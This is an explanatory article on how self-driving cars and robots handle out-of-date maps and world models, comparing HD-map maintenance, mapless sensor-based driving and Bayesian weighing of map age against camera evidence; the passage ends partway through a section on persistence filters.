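# Out-of-date maps and world models: what AI systems should do when the physical world has changed

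## What it means for a map or a model to go out of date

Self-driving cars, household robots and language models all act partly on a world model, which is a stored representation of their surroundings and how those surroundings behave. It can be a detailed road map, a robot's record of a room, or what a neural network learned during training. Cities rebuild junctions and people move mugs, so a model that was right when it was made may be wrong by the time a machine relies on it. It can be hard to decide what the machine should do then, because its sensors can be wrong too.

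A driverless car approaches a junction where its map shows a stop sign, but its camera doesn't detect one. The city may have removed the sign last week, in which case stopping would be a nuisance and might surprise the driver behind. It is also possible that a parked lorry is hiding the sign, and driving on would put the car in front of cross traffic that has no reason to slow down. The map supplies the car's prior, which is what the car believes about the place before it uses its current sensor readings. The camera image is evidence against that prior, but the strength of that evidence is uncertain.

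### Where the old knowledge sits

Road maps come in two grades. A navigation map, also called an SD ("standard definition") map, is used for route guidance. *Evolution of the HD Live Map* (HERE Technologies, 2017) says that the company's early digital maps used links and nodes to show where one could and could not drive, and that it later added the curve and slope of the road. That was enough while a human driver supplied the rest. An HD ("high-definition") map has to serve a computer, so it holds the type and width of each lane, the colour and pattern of the markings, and the signs, poles, guardrails and barriers that HERE's standard maps lacked. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that the industry generally expects HD maps to be accurate to 10 to 20 cm, though they know of no official international requirement.

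An HD map also links objects to traffic rules. *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps* (Pauls, 2024) describes Lanelet2, an open map format that links each stop sign to its stop line and each lane to the signs that govern it. If it is uncertain whether a mapped stop sign is still there, it is also uncertain whether vehicles are still required to stop.

Developers accept the work of keeping maps up to date because maps cover areas beyond the range of sensors. According to Wijaya and colleagues, a map can show what is more than 200 m away and around corners. Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company, compares its maps to memory. In its example, the map shows that a car approaching from the side has a stop sign, so the software can react early if that car is going too fast to stop.

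Indoors, a robot usually builds its own record of its surroundings as it goes. In an example from *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), the robot's memory places a book on the bed, and someone then moves the book to the desk. The memory system replaces the old entry once the robot observes the book on the desk. Between the move and that observation, the entry is wrong, and nothing in it indicates the error.

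Trained weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, are the hardest store to inspect. A language model's facts stop at its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Driving networks can also hold old street layouts in their weights. In online mapping, a network builds a local road map from sensor data while the car drives, supposedly without remembering the place. But *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed that in nuScenes, a dataset that most such research uses, over 80% of the validation and test samples lay less than 5 m from a training sample. When training and test streets were kept separate, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately a model draws map elements. Much of the earlier performance had come from recognising the spot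 and recalling its map. Removing a car's stored map therefore still leaves some old knowledge in the network, which may well keep drawing a crossing that the city has since removed.

### Four causes of one disagreement

Suppose the city did remove the stop sign. The map entry is then stale, meaning that it was correct when recorded but is now wrong because the world has changed. *Mind the map!* (2023) describes such maps as "old maps that used to be accurate". To simulate them, the researchers deleted half the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers from a true map, added a few false crossings and warped the result slightly. In a milder version, they kept the true map half the time, reasoning that much of a real map stays valid over the years.

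Pauls offers a formal test. Let a trained annotator draw a fresh map M′ from current sensor data with a clear view. An element ℓ of the old map is outdated if the fresh map contains nothing that matches it, allowing for the small differences one expects between annotations:

ℓ is outdated ⇔ there is no ℓ′ in M′ such that ℓ′ ≈ ℓ

By this test, replacing a stop sign with an identical one in nearly the same spot does not count as a change. Pauls also points out that whether a map is out of date depends on its use. If workers add mounting posts to a guardrail, the change doesn't affect a program that plans the car's path, but a program that locates the car by radar may detect it.

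The formula does not separate outdated entries from entries that were never correct. An annotator may have put a sign on the wrong arm of the junction, or software may have mistaken an advertisement for a sign. Such an entry's age reveals little about its accuracy, and a new survey with the same software may repeat the mistake. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoids this fault in its experiment on a simulated frozen lake of 64 squares. Each square has one note, copied from the true grid, that marks it as safe ice or a dangerous hole. The experiment flips some squares only after the notes are written, so a note is stale exactly when it marks a hole as safe or ice as dangerous.

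The sign may also be standing where the map puts it while the perception system fails to detect it, because the camera faces low sun or the network doesn't recognise a faded sign. The parked lorry is a slightly different case, since the camera correctly detects the lorry. Pauls therefore sorts map elements into verified, changed and unseen. Something on the map is always out of view, so a car that counted hidden elements as changed could never use its map. Counting them as verified would let a car approve a map whose changed parts all happened to be behind other vehicles. A sign behind a lorry stays unseen, and many driving functions can continue to assume that it is valid. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can provide stronger evidence that a sign has been removed, because a beam that passes straight through the sign's mapped position shows that nothing is there.

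The car may also have mistaken its own position, so that the sign exists and the camera works, but the car is at the next junction along. This failure is awkward because cars use the map to locate themselves. Waymo matches live sensor data against its maps to find a vehicle's exact place on the road, rather than relying on satellite positioning alone. Pauls calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a car cannot check the map without knowing its position, which is harder to find when the map has changed.

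*NavMapFusion* (2025) measures how much an accurate map of the wrong place can mislead a system. Its system draws the road around a car from sensor data, using a navigation map as a guide. It scored 26.6 mAP with the right map and 17.8 when the researchers always gave it the map of another real location in the dataset. A comparable system with no map scored 22.4, so the wrong map was worse than none. Training with a misplaced map one time in ten raised the score with wrong maps to 24.0 but lowered the score with the right map to 24.7. The system trained this way had apparently learned to rely less on the map, even when it was correct.

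Industry lists overlap with these four causes but don't match them exactly. Kuhn (2023), in *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, presented a scheme from the draft of an international standard for automated-driving safety. It separates real-world changes, inaccurate maps, other data errors, localisation errors and interrupted updates. An interrupted update leaves the car's map out of date even though the map company may know that the sign has gone. The scheme covers faults in the map data as the car uses them, so it has no separate category for a blinded camera.

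All four causes can produce the same picture of an empty corner, but they call for different repairs. A stale entry needs an update, and an original error needs a correction at the source. If the camera is failing, the car needs to look again or use another sensor. If the car is wrong about its own position, it needs to work out where it is before it edits the map. A car that treats every mismatch as a change in the world will delete map entries for signs that are still standing.

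### Recorded, confirmed, used

The reliability of a map entry depends on when it was last confirmed, but people tend to ask when it was first recorded. Suppose a survey car recorded a stop sign in March 2023, another car in the fleet last saw it in June 2026, and today's car reaches the junction in December. The entry is more than three years old, but the sign could have vanished unnoticed only in the last six months, so the entry can be safer to rely on than a newer one that nobody has checked.

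Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, build this distinction into a robot's memory. They write the probability that an object is still in its recorded place at time t as

P(t) = π · S(t − τ)

where τ is the time of the last informative look, π is the robot's belief after that look that the object was there, and S is the chance that an object of this sort stays put for the time since. The date of the first record does not appear. Nor does every visit move τ forward. If the robot enters the kitchen and the shelf is out of view, the visit counts as no evidence and the clock keeps running. In the same way, a car that passes the junction while a lorry blocks the view has confirmed nothing.

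*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) describes a robot that adds artificial contrary evidence to its record of any object it has not observed for too long. This lowers the robot's confidence in the record, which gives it a reason to go and look again.

Many databases keep only the date of the last edit, so they don't record when a surveyor checked a place and found nothing to change. Volunteers on OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, address this by adding tags that hold the date of a check. The tag described in the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:check_date:poi* also lets a volunteer record the date when somebody surveyed a street for something, such as benches, and found none. Without such a note, an empty stretch of map can mean that nothing is there or that nobody looked. Trained weights are harder to date than either kind of database,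 because a network does not keep a separate date for each thing it has learned.

### Kinds of change

S in the formula depends on the thing's change rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody alters or removes it. As a baseline for their own method, Canh and colleagues drew up a table by hand of how long objects were expected to stay in place: a day for bread or an apple, one to three days for keys and mugs, one to five years for a sofa, and ten years for a fridge. They had a low opinion of such tables because a particular mug may sit untouched for months. Researchers have measured change rates for roads, and these also vary widely from place to place.

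Wijaya and colleagues describe four layers of an HD map, sorted by how quickly they change. Vehicles and pedestrians change position within seconds, fallen trees and badly parked cars come and go in minutes, roadworks and lane closures last for hours, and lanes, signals and traffic rules change over days or longer. But what to do with the record depends on whether the old state will return, which this ordering doesn't cover.

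A permanent change, such as Waymo's example of an extra lane squeezed into a wide road, needs a new map entry. If the change is temporary, the car should keep the old entry and lay a note over it, because a car that erases a lane for one day of roadworks will have a wrong map the day after. It is hard to tell from the street whether a change is permanent. Pauls regards roadworks in progress as the easy case, since they come with beacons and warning signs. Work that a crew finished overnight is far harder, because the cones have gone, the new markings look as if they had always been there, and the first car to arrive gets no warning. Even the missing stop sign could be a permanent or a temporary change, since a lorry may have flattened it and the city may put it back on Monday.

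Recurring change is different because a map can include it in advance. Waymo mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, where some lanes reverse direction with the traffic flow. A map that shows one fixed direction for such a lane is wrong for part of every day, but including a timetable can prevent this error. Where nobody publishes a timetable, a robot can try to learn one. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) gives each object an estimate of when it tends to be present or absent, and tests the idea on three weeks of observations of a laboratory, made every two hours while the laboratory was in use.

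Additions and removals also need separate treatment. Pauls does not use the idea of a "moved" sign, because road crews usually take out the old sign and put up another. *SceneEdited* (Lin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) likewise scores a map update separately on what is missing from the old map and what should no longer be in it. A removal is easier to check because the map shows where to look, whereas the car has to find a new sign without the map's help.

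Which mistake is more dangerous also depends on what changed. Change detection, the task of deciding from present sensor data whether a stored map still matches the world, can miss a real change or raise a false alarm by reporting a change that did not happen. When a stop sign has been removed, a miss makes the car halt needlessly, but a false alarm about a sign that is still standing can send the car straight across the junction. The danger is reversed for a new stop sign that the map lacks, because missing it is the dangerous error and a false alarm only delays the car by a few seconds, so no single sensitivity setting for the detector is safe in both cases.

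### Four views

People who build and study these systems disagree about what the car at the junction should do. One view is that the map should be surveyed thoroughly and corrected quickly enough that the car can normally rely on it. Another is that the car should trust what its cameras and lasers detect at the corner over any earlier survey. A third is that the car should weigh both sources by age and reliability, so that a single image showing no sign would not override a sighting confirmed yesterday but may override one from three years ago. A fourth is that the car should act on the more cautious reading, which here means stopping even if the sign has probably gone.

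## The case for keeping a detailed map and keeping it current

A well-kept map rarely differs from the camera's view of a junction, so a mismatch is worth investigating.

Waymo, a prominent defender of this view, describes HD maps in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) as "another input" alongside the sensors, one that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Because the map already holds the permanent layout, the onboard computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that better AI cannot fully make up for a missing HD map. Axios adds that the safety standards Waymo promotes also favour its own head start. Waymo's record is weaker evidence for maps than it may seem, because the company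 drives with maps and its 200 million driverless miles can't show how the same cars would have done without them.

### What a map adds to the sensors

Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with camera-based driving systems, builds its maps very differently from Waymo but gives similar reasons for having them. According to Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019), a map reaches beyond the sensors' range and can also fill in nearby things they should detect but can't, such as a stop sign that has fallen over or a sign behind a parked truck. This benefit depends on prompt updates, because an outdated map would make the car stop for a stop sign that the city has removed.

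A map can hold information that a car cannot see even on a clear day. In San Francisco, a car passing a bus stopped near a "Safety Zone" may not exceed 10 mph unless a sign indicates otherwise, and Waymo includes these zones in its map. A map can also store which traffic light governs each lane, which a car has to work out at a large junction where it may detect several lights. In Mobileye's *The road to the future of mobility is being mapped by REM™* (2023), the executive Nimrod Nehushtan blames the difficulty of matching lights to lanes for the lack of cars that warn drivers who are about to run a red light.

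A map also helps the car recognize when something is unusual. In an example from Waymo, one of its cars is on a one-way street when another vehicle approaches in the wrong direction. The car might mistake this for ordinary oncoming traffic if it had no map showing that the street is one-way. The map lets it adjust its speed and path quickly. Similarly, even an outdated map gives the car at the empty corner a reason to check again.

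### From a report to a corrected map

Survey cars can't return to every street each week, so map companies increasingly crowdsource data from vehicles that are on the road for other reasons. Mobileye collects it from ordinary drivers' cars. Software in each car detects lane markings, signs, kerbs and poles and sends compact descriptions of them, about 10 KB per kilometre according to Mobileye's *Road Experience Management*. Before sending data on a stretch of road, the car queries Mobileye's server, which can reject the upload if it has recently collected enough from that road. Mobileye (2026) reports that over 8 million vehicles contributed data from 34 billion miles of driving in 2025, and that its coverage exceeds 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe.

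The pipeline starts with a vehicle that detects a difference between its map and the road. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this on board. GPS gives the car's position to within metres, which is enough to fetch the right piece of map. A neural network then takes in the camera images and a fixed number of slots. Some slots hold elements of the stored map, such as lane dividers and crossings, and the rest are empty. If the images support a stored element, the network gives it a high confidence score and shifts its outline into place. Stored elements with low scores count as outdated, and anything the network draws from an empty slot counts as new. To train the network, the researchers deleted some elements from true maps and inserted fake ones.

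RTMap also estimates how wrong each outline may be. It represents every element as 20 points and predicts a position μ and a spread σ for each point, along each of two horizontal axes. If the true position is m, the training penalty on each axis includes

log(2σ) + |m − μ| / σ

The second term penalizes an error more when σ is small, which discourages false precision. The first term grows with σ, so the network can't avoid the penalty by predicting a large σ everywhere.

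After the drive, a server has to work out which reports describe the same object and merge them. RTMap's server matches points from several passes and combines them with the old map to compute a new position, giving more weight to the more certain ones. In a simplified one-dimensional version, each position has a weight of 1/σ². If the old map puts a kerb at 0 cm with a σ of 10 cm, and a new pass puts it at 30 cm with a σ of 20 cm, the merged position is 6 cm. It would move further towards 30 cm if later passes agreed with the new one.

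Du and colleagues tested this at 15 places where vehicles had driven repeatedly. After the third pass, the map scored 57.6 mAP on straight roads and 55.4 on turns. Without the uncertainty estimates, the scores were 50.7 and 46.5, and the best of the systems they compared it with averaged 39.9 and 28.0. The sample is small, but the gain from repeated passes is large. RTMap was much weaker at detecting changes, recognising only 48.9% of changed scenes and raising a false alarm in about a third of unchanged ones.

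With error rates like these, a company can't safely edit its map after one report. *Incremental Crowd-Source Data Fusion and Map Update Method Based on Driving Data* (2025) therefore puts a separate "change layer" between the detections and the map. Hu, Wu and colleagues recorded drives in Shanghai with Android phones. When their software detects a sign that the map lacks, it adds the sign to the change layer. It then merges later sightings into that entry by averaging the positions and keeping the most frequent sign type.

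The old map helps with this step because position errors usually shift all the signs in the same stretch of video by a similar amount. The error in a known sign's position therefore shows how far to move a new one. Merging the sightings cut the average position error from 7.50 m to 5.66 m, and the correction from known signs cut it further to 3.69 m. That would be accurate enough to send a surveyor to the right corner, but the industry expects an HD map to be accurate to within 10 to 20 cm.

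Editing the map is a separate problem from detecting the change. Lin and colleagues note that a new element must fit the geometry around it, and that detectors often give only a rough outline. *LDMapNet-U* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Baidu, the Chinese technology company, does both with one network. Autonomous cars supply the data and flag stretches of road that may have changed. The system then combines images of each stretch into a view from above, using one trip for roads of up to three lanes and several for wider ones.

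The network receives this view and the old map, draws the new map and matches its lines one-to-one with the old ones where it can. An unmatched new line counts as an addition, and an unmatched old line as a deletion. If two matched lines differ in style, such as a solid line that is now dashed, the network records a change of style. In six cities outside the training data, the best version found 91.5% of the changes, and 83.3% of the changes it reported were real. These figures aren't directly comparable with RTMap's, since the test data differ and Baidu's system doesn't have to produce results while the car is moving.

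Baidu has used the system since April 2024 to update lane-level maps of more than 360 cities. Xia and colleagues credit it with shortening the update cycle from three months to a week and cutting operating costs by 95%. They concede that it is too slow for accidents and short roadworks, which a map company may have to detect within hours.

### How long the map stays wrong

A correction has to wait for enough reports and then for the next release of the map. Let λ be the number of fleet vehicles that pass the spot each day, q the chance that a passing vehicle detects and reports the change, and k the number of reports that the company requires. If vehicles arrive at random, the average delay is

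D = k / (λq) + R

where R is the average wait between the last required report and the release.

Mobileye's figures give a rough idea of λ. If we assume that its coverage amounts to eight million miles of road and that its cars spread their 34 billion miles evenly, each spot gets about 4,250 passes a year, or 12 a day. A far smaller fleet can pass each spot as often in a compact area. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that about 3,000 cars were driving over 4 million driverless miles a week in 11 cities. If we also assume that each city has 2,000 miles of street in the service area, the average is 26 passes a day.

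No fleet covers streets evenly, though. For New York, *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (2018) calculates that 1,179 taxi trips, about 0.25% of one day's total, cover half of the street segments that taxis can scan. The other half is much harder to cover. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) describes an analysis of taxi journeys in nine cities, which found that taxis covered popular streets easily but rarely passed unpopular ones, and might never reach some.

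Suppose three roads have very different traffic, q is one half, which is close to RTMap's detection rate, and the company requires three reports to confirm a change. It releases a new map every week, so a confirmed change is released an average of 3.5 days later.

| Road | Fleet passes per day | Wait for three reports | Total delay | Fleet cars that pass before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
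| Main road | 100 | 1.4 hours | 3.6 days | 356 |
| Side street | 2 | 3 days | 6.5 days | 13 |
| Quiet lane | 0.1 | 60 days | 63.5 days | 6 |

Almost all of the delay on the main road comes from the release schedule, whereas on the quiet lane almost all of it comes from waiting for cars. Hourly releases would correct the map of the main road in about two hours but would shorten the lane's nine-week delay by only three and a half days. Some corrections would take much longer than average, and about one in six changes on the lane would still lack a third report after 90 days.

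Accepting a single report would cut the wait for evidence about the lane to 20 days, but the company would edit the map in response to many false alarms. The real delay may well be longer than the table suggests, because a careful company would also count passes with no reported change as evidence that the lane hadn't changed.

If both roads change equally often, a car on the quiet lane is about 18 times as likely as a car on the main road to be using a wrong map, but few cars use the lane. On every road, the third report comes on average from the sixth vehicle to pass. Faster releases don't help those six vehicles, but they protect the hundreds of cars that follow on the main road. Very few cars follow on the lane, so to protect drivers there, the company would have to send a survey car or hear about the change from the road authority.

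### Cost, delay and the car's own checks

Critics of detailed maps object to their cost and to the delay in updating them. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's founder and chief executive, told UKi Media & Events that a conventional HD map costs about $10 million per city, before any updates. Shashua was promoting a cheaper method, but Lin and colleagues also consider frequent full rebuilds impractical. Baidu's savings suggest that automation can remove much of the cost, but a crowdsourced map still stays wrong at least until somebody drives past the change.

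Defenders of maps reply that a map need not be perfect if the vehicles using it also check it. When a Waymo car detects a changed road, it can reroute itself and share the information with the rest of the fleet in real time. On the quiet lane, with the same q of one half, such a warning would come on average from the second vehicle instead of the sixth. A company can also send a warning on weaker evidence than an edit would need, as long as the warning only makes other cars more careful.

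Developers can also make the map easier to maintain. Nuro, a self-driving company, sees promise in models that take in both an old map and live sensor data. Such a model would learn to use the map where it is correct and cope where it isn't, so the map would need less frequent maintenance. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, stores much less in its map. It argues that a sparse map contains less that can be wrong and makes changes easier to spot. That is plausible on a highway, but a city car's map can't leave out as much, because it has to include Safety Zones and which light governs which lane.

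All of these replies assume that the car can recognise a wrong map and drive safely without it. RTMap missed about half of the changed scenes, and Waymo's recalls are a test of how well such checks work in service. Better sensing would strengthen the replies but weaken the case for the map, since a car that can always cope with a wrong map needs a correct one less.

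## The case for trusting the sensors over the map

A car that can drive safely when its map is wrong should also be able to drive with no detailed map at all. Several developers have drawn that conclusion, and their cars work out the lanes, kerbs and signs afresh on every trip. Their best argument is that maps are slow to update. If a city puts up a stop sign on the quiet lane in the earlier example, an HD map lacks it for nine weeks on average, whereas a camera can detect it on the first day. A car without a detailed map also handles a rebuilt junction like any other junction it has never visited.

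### The companies that dropped HD maps

Tesla tried detailed lane maps before rejecting them. 9to5Google reported in 2019 that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called high-precision maps a "really bad idea" and said they made a system "extremely brittle". In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), argues that cameras already supply enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem". Elluswamy said in another talk that Tesla doesn't use HD maps and that its cars get road edges and lanes from onboard perception.

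Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, takes a similar position. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* calls the software "mapless" and says it can spread easily to new cities because it does not require HD maps. Wayve (2026) reports that its cars drove in over 500 cities in a year without tuning for each city beforehand. Slides from Wayve list Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as absent from its training data, and Seattle and Vancouver as having contributed a little. The robotaxi service it launched in London with Uber in September 2026 is a much easier test because, according to Just Auto, the company has trained its software on London's roads since 2018.

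*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted online mapping. It also lists Mobileye and Baidu, which maintain enormous maps, so a company can use online mapping without giving up its stored map.

Leaving out the HD map should also make expansion cheaper. Nuro points out that a company that depends on one must map a whole area before earning anything there, and that places with little traffic may never repay the cost. Tesla's robotaxis have yet to show this advantage. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven metropolitan areas, with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area and growing numbers of unsupervised cars in the other six. But The Standard reported that in July 2026 an analyst asked why the cars still numbered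 in the dozens when Waymo had about 3,000. Musk replied that Tesla was balancing expansion with safety, which suggests that mapping was never the main obstacle.

### From camera images to lanes

An online mapping network first converts the images from cameras around the car into a single view from above. Early systems then labelled each small cell of this view as a lane marking, a kerb or something else. A program that plans the car's path also needs to know which cells belong to the same line, so HDMapNet grouped them into lines in a further step. Its successors VectorMapNet and MapTR predict whole lines directly. Lou and colleagues treat these two as representative of the methods that industry has proposed.

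Like RTMap, MapTR works with a fixed number of slots, but all of them start empty. Each slot can produce one map element as an ordered list of points. Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, use a network of this type, in which the query for point j of element i is

q(i, j) = q(i) + q(j)

Here q(i) is a learned list of numbers for the slot, and q(j) is another for the point's place in the sequence. The network compares the queries with one another, which helps the points of a line fit together. It then uses each query to collect information from the relevant part of the overhead view. For each slot, it outputs an element type, a confidence score and the points' coordinates.

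Zhang and colleagues ran their system on a golf cart at the University of California, San Diego, with two front cameras and a lidar. A single frame can be noisy or partly blocked, so they combined the predictions from many frames in a grid of half-metre cells and kept the lines that recurred. At a junction with roadworks, the result correctly showed that temporary barriers had narrowed a road, a change missing from an old satellite map. On the other side of the same junction, a row of orange traffic posts blocked the view, and the predicted road edges were garbled.

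Tesla has since stopped drawing the road as a separate step. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a single network that takes in about 30 seconds of video from all the cameras, the route and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration. One reason for the change is that information gets lost between a program that detects things and a program that plans. If a branch half covers a stop sign, for example, the detection program may have to report the sign as either present or absent, without passing its uncertainty to the planner.

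### What a "mapless" car still stores

A mapless car still needs a navigation map to find its destination. Observatorio Global's *Wayve Wants to Take On Waymo* notes that Wayve relies on standard navigation maps. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, says that the system relies mainly on its cameras but is more accurate with the latest map data, and tells owners to check that they have it.

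These thinner maps go out of date too. Map Happenings (2022), a blog by a veteran of MapQuest and Apple Maps, calls even speed limits "horribly hard" to keep current, and doubts that any private fleet could cover America's four million miles of road every day. An error in a navigation map usually does less harm than one in an HD map, since a closed street on the route forces the car to take a detour. According to Tesla's October 2025 release notes, reproduced by Electrek (2025), the company had moved routing into the vision network so that the car could deal with blocked roads in real time. But an outdated speed limit can be dangerous if no sign is in view to correct it.

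The network's weights hold a different kind of knowledge, which is what roads are usually like. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this can affect what the network draws:

P(layout | image) ∝ P(image | layout) × P(layout)

The last term is the prior, and for a network it depends largely on how common each layout was in the training data. Suppose that 5% of the training roads were forks and the rest ran straight, and that the camera image is ten times as likely to come from a fork as from a straight road. The probability of a fork is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, so the best guess is still a straight road. If half of the training roads had been forks, the same image would make the probability 91%. In thick fog, where the image fits both layouts equally well, the probability stays at the 5% from the training data. Training pushes a network's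 predictions in the same direction, though the network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

Lou and colleagues found errors of this sort in tests on nuScenes. They chose 100 scenes where the two sides of the road matched and 100 where they didn't, such as forks and merges. MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric, and VectorMapNet drew 60 that way. MapTR also drew 19 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric, so not every error came from a bias toward symmetry. The researchers attribute that bias partly to unbalanced training data and partly to network design. Further training on asymmetric roads improved the results.

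In this sense the weights are also a map, but mostly of typical roads, so local changes affect them less than they affect an HD map. When a city rebuilds a junction, the HD map's entry for it becomes wrong, but the share of junctions with that layout across the country hardly changes. The weights' general knowledge becomes inaccurate mainly when a country introduces a new kind of sign or marking, or when a company brings its cars to a country where the roads look different. Tesla's manual warns drivers in newly added countries to be "overly cautious" because the system has to adapt to local infrastructure and traffic over time.

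The San Diego experiment shows how much local training can matter. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on nuScenes scored 48.8 mAP on other nuScenes scenes but only 13.0 on the campus. After they added campus data to the training, it scored 56.9 there. But they randomly split more than 2,100 samples from about 3.3 km of road into training and test sets, so some of the gain may have come from memorizing those streets, the problem that *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found in nuScenes. To that extent, the network's weights contain a map of real places, which can become outdated.

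### Correcting what the weights hold

Dropping the HD map therefore removes most of the knowledge that goes stale quickly, but the knowledge left in the network's weights is harder to inspect. A map company can delete a stop sign from its database. If a car without an HD map keeps stopping where a sign used to be, its developer has to collect suitable examples, retrain the network and send the new version to every car, because nobody can look up that corner in the weights.

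Tesla is well placed to correct how its cars read the road. Moravy (2026), in *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, told a US Senate committee that Tesla's robotaxi software had learned from over 6.5 billion miles of driving and that the company improves its network through over-the-air updates. If the software misreads forks, one update can correct the error on every road at once, including roads that no fleet car has visited. But retraining is a clumsy way to fix an error at a single corner, because it may also change how the car behaves elsewhere.

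In reply to the worry about inspection, Elluswamy says engineers can prompt the same network to output road boundaries and traffic signs, or to explain a decision in words. This would help them find a wrongly drawn kerb, but they couldn't tell whether the network had drawn it from the image or from training, since the output mixes the two. To test this directly, they could remove a stop sign from a recorded scene and check whether the car still stops.

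Tesla has a tool that might make this possible, a second network that generates artificial video for all the cameras and responds to the car's actions. Engineers use it to replay old failures with new software, or to add a car that cuts in. In one replay Elluswamy showed in 2026, the stop sign was missing from the generated scene. Elluswamy reasonably considered this unimportant because the test concerned a pedestrian, but a test for remembered signs would need much tighter control over such details.

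### What the cameras cannot supply

Nuro objects to relying on online mapping alone mainly because the sensors have a limited range and field of view. Elluswamy concedes that a camera can't see around a corner, but replies that people manage with the same limitation and that extra equipment at junctions would be a "cherry on the cake". A car can also slow down where its view is poor.

Cars that rely on sensors alone compare less well with people on familiar roads, where drivers remember what is around the bend. Elluswamy says that 30 seconds of video may not always be enough and that one might in theory want "infinite history". A stored map can replace at least part of that history and leave the car with less video to process. Without a map, a car may miss the same stop sign every day if a tree has grown over it.

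Bad weather causes a similar problem. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that rain, snow, fog, low light and direct sun can "significantly degrade performance". A map would still show where the lanes run under snow, but it wouldn't show a pedestrian in fog. A car with a map therefore has to slow down too, so the map's advantage is smaller than it first appears.

Some rules are also invisible to sensors even in clear weather, such as the speed limit at San Francisco's Safety Zones. A developer could add such a rule to the navigation map, but that brings back a map that somebody has to maintain. The developer could instead hope that the network learns the rule from local drivers, which works only if they obey it. Lou and colleagues also showed that people can cause errors in a map built from sensor data by physically changing the scene, though further training made their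 network more resistant to such changes.

The most serious objection may be that roads change too slowly to justify giving up the map. Nuro recalls that developers once feared roads would change too quickly, but found that many mapped features away from construction sites stayed the same for months or years. If a city put up one new stop sign a year for every hundred already standing, the delays calculated earlier would leave a map missing about one stop sign in 575 on quiet lanes and one in 10,000 on main roads. A car relying only on its cameras would have to miss fewer signs than that to do better than one relying only on the map.

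It is hard to tell whether today's cars meet that standard. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, reports over 230,000 tests at traffic lights, roundabouts, crossings and similar features in six cities, with no safety-critical events. The pass rate at intersections was 99.2%, but a car can fail such a test without overlooking a sign. Tesla also reports fewer collisions with the system engaged than in manual driving, though it acknowledges these figures don't control for weather or for how often the cars encountered construction zones.

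The case for trusting the sensors should be strongest at roadworks, because a crew can close and reopen a lane before any map company publishes the change. *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) describes a Wayve car driving through roadworks on a London test run in February 2026. Yet Tesla still lists construction zones among the places where its driver may have to take over.

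## The case for weighing the map by its age and reliability

In the Bayesian view, the map and the camera are two pieces of evidence about the same corner, and neither automatically overrides the other. The map counts for less the longer it has gone unconfirmed. To combine the two, the car needs estimates of how often corners like this one change and how often its camera is wrong.

### One look at the corner

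Suppose that stop signs disappear at a constant change rate c. The chance that a sign is still standing at time t after its last confirmation is then

S(t) = exp(−ct)

The car now reaches the junction and its camera detects no sign. Let u be the chance that the camera overlooks a sign that is there, and f the chance that it reports a sign where there is none. Bayes' rule gives

P(standing | no detection) = uS / (uS + (1 − f)(1 − S))

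The term uS covers the case where the sign is standing but the camera misses it, and the other term covers the case where the sign is gone and the camera correctly detects nothing.

In this invented example, 0.5% of signs disappear each month, the camera misses 10% of real signs, and it reports a sign at 1% of the places that have none.

| Months since last confirmed | Chance the sign stands, before looking | Chance after the camera detects nothing |
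|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 6 | 97% | 77% |
| 12 | 94% | 62% |
| 24 | 89% | 44% |
| 60 | 74% | 22% |

In every row, the camera's failure to detect a sign cuts the odds that the sign is standing by a factor of about ten. With a month-old record, the odds fall from 200 to 1 to 20 to 1. With a two-year-old record, they start at only 8 to 1, so the same image makes it slightly more likely than not that the sign has gone. The two outcomes are equally likely when the record is about 19 months old. If the camera detects a sign, the chance that one is standing is above 99% in every row, because this camera so rarely reports a sign that isn't there.

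Age is only part of what makes a record reliable. If 2% of map entries were wrong from the start, the 95% in the first row falls to 80%, while the 44% for the two-year-old record falls only to 40%. For a fresh map, the quality of the original survey can matter more than its age. Whether the car should stop depends on both these percentages and how bad each mistake would be.

### The persistence filter

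A robot sees the same objects repeatedly, so it needs a running estimate of whether each one is still there. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, compute this with a separate "persistence filter" for each object on the map. Between looks, the probability that the object is still there decays along the survival curve, and each look raises or lowers it according to Bayes' rule. An update takes the same time however long the object's history is.

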